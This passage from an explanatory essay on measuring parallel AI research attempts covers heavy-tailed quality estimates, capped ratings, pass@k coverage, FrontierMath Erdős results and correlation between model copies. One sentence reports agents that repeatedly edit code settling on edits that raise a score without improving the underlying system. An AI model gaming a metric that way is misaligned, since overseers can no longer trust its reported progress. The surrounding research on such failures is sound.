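Statisticians often plot the estimate of α against the threshold and look for a range of thresholds where the estimate is stable. Clauset and colleagues recommend having at least about 50 results above the threshold. With 50 results and α = 2, the standard error is 0.28.

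### Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution

The Hill estimator takes a power law for granted. A more flexible approach is to fit a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which can also represent exponential tails and tails with a ceiling. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which a result exceeds a high threshold approximately follows this formula:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

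The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ sets the weight of the tail. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). A negative ξ limits results to at most σ/|ξ| above the threshold. These three cases correspond, in order, to the Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull families for the best of N results.

Analysts fit the distribution by choosing a threshold, subtracting it from every result above it, and finding the ξ and σ that make the excesses most probable. They then raise the threshold and check that ξ stays about the same. For a lognormal, ξ falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but so slowly that it can look like a stable positive number.

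In the invented sample, the excesses over 10 are 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30. The best fit has ξ ≈ 0.17 and σ ≈ 8.3, which implies an α of about 6, whereas the Hill estimator gave 1.76. The five numbers are only 3% less probable under an exponential tail than under the best fit, and only 14% less probable under Hill's power law, so five results are too few to distinguish a thin tail from a very heavy one.

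### Testing a power law against its rivals

Clauset and colleagues combine these ideas into a procedure that can also reject a power law. The analyst first tries many thresholds, estimates α for each, and measures the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the data. The analyst then keeps the threshold with the smallest gap. In their hardest tests, finding the threshold accurately took around 1,000 results in the tail.

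The analyst then checks whether a true power law would plausibly produce a gap this large. She generates thousands of artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. She then fits a power law to each from scratch, including the threshold. If no more than 10% of the artificial data sets fit worse than the real one, she rejects the power law.

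Even if a power law passes the earlier tests, another distribution may fit the data equally well. The last step compares how probable the data are under each distribution and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The result can be inconclusive.

The researchers applied the procedure to 24 data sets, from earthquakes to book sales, and 17 were consistent with a power law. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, gave convincing support for it. They could rule out a lognormal in only one case, the sizes of files downloaded from the web, and a power law did not fit those either. With samples of 100 or fewer, the rejection test typically failed to rule out a power law even when the data were lognormal or exponential.

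When a power law and a lognormal fit existing results equally well, either can describe those results, but the best result of a larger batch remains uncertain. For example, if a power law with α = 2 and a lognormal have the same value and slope at the top 1%, the power law's value is 1.6 times as high at the 1 in 10,000 level and about four times as high at 1 in a million. A thousand attempts would not be enough to distinguish the two reliably, although they predict very different best results from a million attempts.

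### When averages mislead

A heavy tail also affects the average. For a power law with a minimum of 1, the true average is α/(α − 1), provided that α is above 1. The variance is finite only when α is above 2. Below that, the usual formula for the error of an average fails because the sample variance it uses keeps growing as more data come in.

At α = 1.5, for example, halving the typical error of the average takes eight times as many attempts, compared with four times as many under a normal distribution. At α = 1.2 it takes 64 times as many.

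The sample average is also likely to be too low. At α = 1.2 the true average is 6, and the top 1 in 1,000 results contribute 32% of it. A batch of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none of those results, and in that case its expected average is only 4.1. A few other batches contain an enormous result and have an average far above 6. A difference between two AI systems' average results could therefore easily be due to one lucky run.

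When α is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the sample average does not settle as the sample grows. At α = 0.5, a batch ten times as large typically has an average ten times as high, even if the system has not improved. Real results presumably have some upper limit, which makes the true average finite, but the sample average still tends to grow with batch size until batches are large enough to include results near that limit. The median and other percentiles are safer because they exist for every distribution, but they don't measure how much the rarest results are worth.

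### Ratings with a ceiling

Automated research adds a more basic difficulty because somebody has to score each result. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of AI agents that search cancer data for findings and review one another's papers. The reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on support, soundness, significance and originality, so a useful finding and one that transforms cancer treatment could both get a 4 for significance. Any scale with a top score, including the common 1 to 5, cuts off the measured tail at that score, however heavy the real tail is.

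The weight of the tail also depends on how much a point on the rating scale is worth. Suppose ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of half a point. A result at the edge of the top 1% is then worth 2.2 times the median if each extra point doubles the value, and 15 times the median if each extra point multiplies it by ten. The ratings are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to measure the weight of the tail unless raters also say how much a point is worth.

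Bounded ratings can still show where in the distribution two groups differ. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares 200 human product ideas with 200 from GPT-4, based on how likely people said they would be to buy each product. It uses quantile regression, which compares groups at chosen percentiles instead of only at the average. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average, and their lead was largest from the 80th percentile up. This is useful evidence about the better ideas, but the top fifth of 200 is 40 ideas, far too many to represent the rare exceptions that determine a tail index.

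Paired comparisons avoid the ceiling because the scores they produce have no upper limit. Judges see two results at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. In the *Bradley–Terry* model, the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If judges prefer A to B nine times out of ten, and B to C equally often, A is 81 times as strong as C.

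But strength measures how reliably judges prefer one result to another, not how much more the preferred result is worth. A small but obvious improvement could win every comparison. To convert strengths into values, judges would also need to compare against some results of known value.

The cancer system partly does this. An agent compares related papers in a tournament, with some previously accepted papers as reference points. It then scores each paper from 0 to 1, so the scores are again capped.

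### Raters who disagree

Asking experts to estimate value directly, in money or in months of work saved, removes the ceiling that a rating scale imposes, but it also lets their errors create a false tail. If 10,000 results were equally valuable and a rater misjudged each by a random factor whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be around 40 times the median, and the estimates would look lognormal.

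Several independent ratings per result reduce this effect. Averaging the logarithms of 16 raters' estimates cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, and the highest estimate falls to about 2.5 times the median. In a large batch, two raters per result are enough to separate real variation from noise, because if their errors are independent, the covariance between the logarithms of their estimates equals the variance in the logarithm of true quality.

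Girotra and colleagues' experiment used many raters per idea. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research systems, mentions a study that recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to judge the novelty of ideas from people and language models. The survey still lists judging novelty reliably as a key challenge. Adding raters does not remove errors that they all share, such as overrating confident writing.

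Language models can differ widely when they rate the same research. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 AI-generated economics papers with 41 by human authors, using two language models that its researchers had trained on publication decisions. One model gave the AI papers an average probability of 0.309 of being exceptional, and the other gave them 0.021, about 15 times lower. For the human papers, the averages were 0.605 and 0.338. Both models rated the human papers higher, so the ranking of the two groups seems fairly secure, but how likely the AI papers are to be exceptional remains uncertain. Averaging the two models doesn't resolve this, because the result comes almost entirely from the higher estimate.

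### Late value and missing results

The importance of a result may take years to become clear. The papers from 1981 had 16 years to accumulate citations, and a comparable count for the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 would not be possible until 2042.

Researchers who cannot wait for citations to accumulate use substitutes. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) scores an AI-generated idea by the citations of similar human papers. The AI ideas averaged 0.387, against 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same starting papers. But when the method was tested on human papers, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' own citations. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is too weak to judge a single idea reliably. The method also hides the tail, because an exceptional idea gets an ordinary score if similar papers have ordinary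 citation counts. It would be slower but better to keep every result and have experts rate a sample again after a few years.

Selection before release can also distort the tail. If a laboratory releases everything above a fixed level of quality, the tail index stays the same, because the upper part of a power law is a power law with the same exponent. If the chance of release rises with quality, the released results look more heavy-tailed than the full set of attempts. For example, if the true index is 2 and the chance of release grows as the square root of a result's value, the released results have an apparent index of 1.5. Holding back the most valuable results for commercial reasons would make the released results look less heavy-tailed.

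To judge how quality is distributed, outsiders need to know how many attempts were made and how good the rejected ones were. A laboratory can provide this information by logging every attempt and having experts rate a random sample of the rejected ones.

### No estimate yet for AI research

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of a tail index for AI-generated research. The nearest thing is probably a count in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, where only 7 of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) scored above the median human paper on both idea quality and execution. About a quarter of human papers would do so if the two scores were independent.

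This count gives one point on a survival curve, and estimating a slope requires at least two. Counting how many AI papers beat the top tenth of human papers would add another, but the scale stops at 1, so we would still learn little about exceptional value.

Estimating properly how heavy the tail is would take a lot of expert time. If the power-law part of the tail begins at the top 0.8%, as it does for citations, it would take about 6,000 attempts to get 50 results in that part, and experts would have to judge enough of the attempts to find those 50. OpenAI's batch of roughly 4,000 problems would yield about 33 such results.

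## How often does at least one attempt solve a problem?

Some research attempts either succeed or fail, such as an attempt to prove a conjecture or to write a program that passes a set of tests. Nobody has to rate the results to measure a batch of these attempts. The natural measure is *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Researchers call it *pass@k* when each problem gets k attempts.

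If a single attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the average of this chance over a set of problems, and it depends heavily on how p varies from one problem to the next.

### Estimating coverage

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a problem and two succeed. To estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed, you could put the observed 20% success rate into the formula, which gives 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. This method gives answers that are slightly too low on average, because underestimating the success rate raises the predicted chance that all three attempts fail by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

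Chen and colleagues introduced a better method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It looks at every way of picking three of the ten attempts and counts how many contain no success. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts from ten, and 56 ways to pick three from the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. For n attempts with c successes, the formula is

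pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, give a short proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any k attempts picked without regard to their outcomes are k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The method works only for k up to n, because nobody can pick twenty attempts out of ten.

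Two runs of GPT-5 Pro show why the variation in p matters. Epoch AI ran the model in two different set-ups on 48 problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight different problems. If every problem had the same 12.5% chance of being solved in each run, two runs would solve about eleven on average. If six problems were certain to be solved and the rest were impossible, two runs would still solve only six.

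### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models it tested are now far behind the best, but few later experiments have made as many attempts per problem. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, the tiny model Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On the programming contest problems in CodeContests, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1%.

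Repeated attempts also helped with fixing reported bugs in real software. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

The MATH figures probably overstate the models' ability. An attempt counted as a success if its final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning, and a model with 10,000 tries can reach some answers by luck. The software results are more convincing because a lucky guess rarely passes a suite of tests.

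None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training data contained too little code.

For most of the other models and tasks, Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve described coverage fairly well:

coverage ≈ e^(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive constants that differ between models and tasks. When coverage is close to 100%, this curve implies that the share of unsolved problems is about a × k^(−b), which is a power law.

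### Why the unsolved share falls so slowly

A power law is surprising for independent attempts. If each attempt at a problem has probability p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 10%, every 22 extra attempts cut that chance about tenfold. Under a power law, each tenfold cut instead requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor.

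In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked Brown and colleagues' data on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, but the average across problems followed a power law. This happens because easy problems are solved early, and those still unsolved after many attempts nearly all have tiny success rates.

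If every problem has a success rate of 50%, ten attempts leave 0.1% of problems unsolved and a hundred leave practically none. If the rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share left unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9.1% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred.

The general result takes only a few steps. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across problems, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. At b = 1 the density near zero is flat, and a smaller b means more problems with tiny success rates. The unsolved share after k attempts is

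U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

When k is large, only values of p near zero contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting t = kp gives

U(k) ≈ ∫ e^(−t) × C × (t/k)^(b−1) × dt/k, with t running from 0 to ∞

Every k can now come out of the integral, and what is left inside is the gamma function:

U(k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

So a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero makes the unsolved share fall as k^(−b). Intuitively, k attempts solve most problems whose success rate is well above 1/k and few whose rate is well below it, and the share of problems with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a true power law in coverage implies this density near zero.

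The exponent b is a tail index for difficulty. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the share of problems that need more than x attempts on average falls as x^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. If b is 1 or less, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, even though every problem is solvable.

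The share of problems that no attempt solves eventually falls exponentially as attempts are added, provided no problem's success rate is near zero. If the set includes problems a model can never solve, the unsolved share levels off at the fraction of the set they make up.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Many open research problems probably have tiny success rates. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

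Every conjecture is a formal statement in Lean, and an agent must prove either it or its negation. The researchers gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300 and 72 working hours. The agents had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The verifier accepted only complete proofs of the exact statement, so false positives should be extremely rare. False negatives are more likely, because a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

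A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If the 68 were a random sample of similar conjectures, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate from 0.4% to 10%. By the rule of three, a model that solved none could still have a true rate of up to about 4%. The single run is therefore weak evidence about how much better Astra is.

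Astra's budget was also larger than planned. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. The researchers later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

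### Fourteen successes in 192 attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra that did not follow the benchmark's rules, some with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These attempts are rare evidence of what happens when an AI system tries the same open problem more than once. The counts below include the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
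|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None solved |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The table omits seven other conjectures that remained unsolved because they had fewer than two completed attempts.

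Of the 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, a pooled success rate of 7.3%. If every conjecture had that rate, three attempts at each would solve 1 − 0.927³, or 20%, of the 61 conjectures in the table. That is about twelve, but Astra solved only five. The next table compares the pooled prediction with estimates calculated from the separate counts using Chen and colleagues' formula.

| Attempts per conjecture | Conjectures solved if all had the pooled rate | Estimate from the separate counts |
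|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 5.0 |

Part of the gap exists because ten of the 192 attempts were on problems 74 and 126, and all ten succeeded, which raises the pooled success rate. Weighting each problem equally lowers the average success rate to 5.2% and the prediction for three attempts from twelve to nine.

The rest of the gap comes from differences between conjectures. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, and the last five solutions raised the success rate but not the coverage. If every attempt had a 7.3% chance of success, six successes in six attempts at a given problem would happen less than once in six million times. For a given average success rate, coverage from several attempts is highest when all problems are equally hard.

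The separate estimates are also rough. Some of the 56 unsolved conjectures had only two attempts, so the last row is accurate only if a third would also have failed. The researchers did not fix the number of attempts in advance, and if they tried promising conjectures more often, even the separate counts could be misleading.

### The cost of each extra solution

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five conjectures. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two of them, so the other attempts cost about $200,000 and solved three, or about $67,000 per solution.

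The contrast is even sharper at the real prices. The benchmark run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions at about $12,000 each, including the disproof of problem 1 that went over budget. The remaining $183,000 or so paid for only two more solutions, to problems 548 and 571, at about $92,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money was spent on failed attempts.

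Repetition may not have produced the extra solutions. All ten successes that cost less than $300 were on problems 74 and 126, which Astra had already solved in the benchmark run. Each solution to the other three conjectures cost more than $300, so a strict $300 limit would have excluded them.

The larger budget may have mattered most for problem 571, since its solution cost $617, more than the benchmark run allowed even at the real prices. Problem 548 looks more like luck, since the benchmark attempt failed after spending at least $545 and another attempt succeeded for $363. One success in three attempts is too little evidence to tell whether budget or luck explains either result.

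A stronger attempt can also replace many weaker ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems on the benchmark's hardest tier, and that a single run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share.

### What zero successes show

Astra failed in all 172 attempts on 56 conjectures, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on its average success rate across those attempts. The limit for any one conjecture is much higher, at 63% after three failures and 45% after five. Astra could therefore have a good chance of solving one or two of the 56, provided that its chances on most of the others are very small.

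However many attempts fail, we can't tell from the failures alone whether the success rate is zero or very small. A conjecture may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case every attempt will fail.

Failures by one model are also weak evidence that the next will fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, described AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Twelve of the 17 were new since the paper. Only seven of the conjectures unsolved at the time of the paper were outside the group of 56, on which Astra had failed every time, so at least five of the new solutions were to conjectures in that group.

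An earlier experiment made more attempts per problem, on easier problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5's coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. A pure power law would cut the unsolved share by the same proportion at every doubling, but here the first doubling cut it by about 8% and the last by less than 3%. Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains and expected coverage to level off below 50%.

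As a check, it drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each of them 100 more times. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. After 132 failures in total on each problem, GPT-5's success rate on each was probably below about 2.3%. But ten problems are a small sample. If GPT-5 could solve one in twenty of the unsolved problems, a random draw of ten would miss all the solvable ones about 60% of the time.

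The predicted ceiling may have been right for GPT-5, but it did not hold for later models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same tiers. Epoch AI had revised the problem set in the meantime, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the revisions alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

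### Predicting coverage beyond the attempts made

Because large batches are expensive, researchers want to predict coverage at 1,000 attempts from a few dozen. The simplest method is to plot coverage against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through the points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that these lines often predict coverage above 100%.

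The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent. They also differ in precision, which ordinary regression ignores. And a power law may appear only after many attempts. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger at first but shrinks faster, so the second eventually dominates. A power law fitted to the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.4% of problems will be unsolved at k = 1,000, but the real share is 2.6%.

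Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary between problems. They assume these rates follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density at a success rate p near zero has the form p^(b−1). They find the curve that makes the observed success counts most probable, then use it to calculate coverage for any k. Schaeffer and colleagues had already fitted a distribution of this kind, but they sorted the success rates into bins of unequal width, which distorted the fit and made the predicted coverage too low at large k.

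The newer method also distributes its attempts unevenly. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. Easy problems need fewer attempts because success rates of 25% and 75% give almost the same prediction for 1,000 attempts. In tests on data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, the method came closer to the true coverage than earlier methods did. It assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failures. The researchers could not check its accuracy for success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

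Singh and Singh show that every such prediction depends on its assumed curve. Suppose you try each of many problems once and solve half. Every problem might have a 50% success rate, in which case a second attempt at each would raise coverage to 75%. Or half the problems might be solvable on every attempt and the other half impossible, in which case coverage would stay at 50%. You couldn't find out which is true by adding more problems with one attempt each, but you could by attempting each problem a second time.

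The same ambiguity arises with any number of attempts per problem. If each problem gets n attempts, the chance of seeing a given number of successes is a degree-n polynomial in the problem's success rate p, averaged over problems. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. When k is greater than n, different distributions of success rates can usually produce the same data from n attempts but different coverage after k attempts.

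To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh used data from Brown and colleagues to work out which values would be compatible with 16 or 64 attempts per problem. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Problems and model | Unsolved share after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts each | Range compatible with 64 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
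| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the largest compatible value for Llama-3-70B on MATH is about 2,600 times the smallest. With 64 attempts, the ranges are narrow. But these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so chance does not distort the counts. A real set of about a hundred problems would leave more uncertainty.

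Singh and Singh also tested the beta distribution. Fitted to 64 attempts per problem, it predicted an unsolved share of 4.3% for Llama-3-70B on MATH, compared with a best estimate of 3.0%. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001%, about 200 times too low. Almost all of GSM8K's unsolved share came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. Its success rate on every other problem was above 20%. Because the fitted curve was smooth and based mainly on easy problems, it assigned almost no probability to a problem that hard.

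Most of the Erdős conjectures had between two and five attempts, too few to predict what a hundred would achieve. If each attempt by Astra had a 1% chance of solving any of the 56 unsolved conjectures it was tried on, there would still be an 18% chance that all 172 attempts failed, and a hundred new attempts at each conjecture would solve about 35 of them. The failures are also consistent with Astra being unable to solve any of the 56, in which case all the new attempts would fail. With a limit of $300 per attempt, the new attempts would cost up to $1.7 million.

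## Do parallel attempts explore different ideas or repeat each other?

A hundred more attempts at an unsolved conjecture add little if they all pursue the same argument. Copies of one model word their work differently, but they often start from the same idea and fail at the same step.

### Why copies resemble each other

Copies of a model have identical parameters, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is. Given the same prompt, they differ only in their random choice of words. If the model gives one approach a probability of 90%, about 90 of 100 copies will take it, and the first few steps often determine the later ones. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes four runs of a search agent that began with the same query and found the same wrong award number in the wrong paper. All four used up their budgets without finding the record they needed.

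Later stages of training can make copies of a model more alike. Many developers use preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of the Tulu 3 model before and after this stage, on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between the errors of two copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. At a correlation of 1, the copies would always be wrong on the same questions.

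Research agents also draw on the same literature. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train faults out of small language models. Of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that builds on a 2023 paper. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation.

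Those agents could read each other's results, so part of the agreement may be imitation. But agents can also converge before they have many results to copy. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had 104 hours to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public dataset.

Feedback can narrow the search further. According to *Beneath the Diff* (2026), agents that repeatedly edit code to raise a score settle on a small set of edits that reliably raise it, sometimes without improving the underlying system.

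### Two ways to count effective attempts

A simple model splits the quality of an attempt into two parts. The first is how well the AI's usual approach suits the problem, which is the same for every copy. The second is the luck of the individual run. The correlation r between two attempts is the share of the variance in quality that comes from the first part.

Averaging many attempts removes the luck but leaves the shared part. If each attempt has variance σ², the variance of the average of N attempts is

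σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Independent attempts would give σ²/N, so for an average the *effective number of attempts* is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, no quantity of copies is worth more than two independent attempts.

The formula comes from survey sampling. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies it to five different models that each classified the same software packages. The number of positive votes per package had 3.1 times the variance expected from independent votes. The five models were therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones (5/3.1), which implies an r of about 0.52.

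Correlation does less damage to a search for the best result. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and measure it in standard deviations from the average:

quality = √r × S + √(1 − r) × L

Here S is the shared part and L is the luck of one attempt, both with a standard deviation of 1. Every copy has the same S, so S can't help one attempt beat another, and over many problems it averages to zero. The best of N therefore depends on the largest L:

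expected gain from N correlated attempts = √(1 − r) × expected gain from N independent attempts

The best of 1,000 independent attempts is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between attempts is r = 0.5, this falls to 2.29, about the same as for 55 independent attempts. The table shows results for 1,000 attempts at other correlations.

| Correlation (r) | Effective number for an average | Effective number for the best result |
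|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 |

For the best result, the effective number grows without limit, roughly as N^(1 − r). With r = 0.5, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts raises it from 55 to about 190. The best result is also less predictable when attempts are correlated, because a problem that doesn't suit the model lowers the results of the whole batch. With 1,000 attempts, the standard deviation of the best result from one problem to the next is 0.35 if they are independent and 0.75 if r = 0.5.

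### How strongly attempts are correlated

Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet against each other on which of two answers was right. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes ten copies worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The paper also reports that the effective number of forecasters stayed near 1.4 at every market size, but that number was calculated from the correlation, so the flat accuracy is better evidence that extra copies add little. The questions concern popular misconceptions, which may make the copies' errors unusually similar.

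The repeated attempts on Erdős conjectures allow a rough estimate of how correlated the outcomes are when several attempts target the same research problem. Astra's average success rate per conjecture was 5.2%, but the separate counts imply that if one attempt at a conjecture succeeded, another attempt at it would succeed about 68% of the time, which is a correlation of about 0.67.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the two conjectures that Astra solved every time. Some of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty, which would affect any solver, so replacing Astra with a mixture of equally good systems would remove only the part specific to Astra.

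### Thousands of ideas, few of them distinct

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had an AI agent produce 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. They converted each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, where identical vectors have a similarity of 1. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the agent produced more.

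If duplicates add nothing, the best of the 4,000 ideas can be expected to be only as good as the best of 200. For normally distributed quality, that lowers the expected best from 3.6 to 2.7 standard deviations above the average. For a power law with a tail index of 2, it divides the expected best by about 4.5. Duplication therefore does the most harm when quality is heavy-tailed, which is also when large batches would otherwise help most. However, the count of 200 depends on the cutoff for counting two ideas as duplicates, and repeating an idea still has some value if the first attempt carried it out badly.

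Tang and Yang measured the breadth of ideas from newer models in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. For each idea, the system received five published papers on a topic and had to propose something new. An earlier version covered 37,802 ideas in AI and machine learning, from four agent frameworks and six models. The current version covers 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, from five frameworks and five models.

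The researchers then averaged the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between pairs of ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The gap appeared in every field except mathematics. Ideas from GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, were the least spread out, at 0.518. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

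Duplicates barely lower an average distance, so a gap of 7.5% can't be compared directly with a duplication rate of 95%. If 4,000 ideas consisted of 20 copies each of 200 ideas, only 0.5% of all pairs would be identical, and the average distance would be only about 0.5% lower than for the 200 originals. Tang and Yang's measure therefore shows how spread out the ideas are, but it can't be converted into an effective number of attempts.

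Other comparisons also find AI ideas more alike than human ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* pools five datasets and reports that average cosine similarity is 0.09 higher among AI ideas (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14). Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, report lower diversity even when the AI ideas come from independent sessions, so agents can converge without imitating each other.

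### Whether variety improves results

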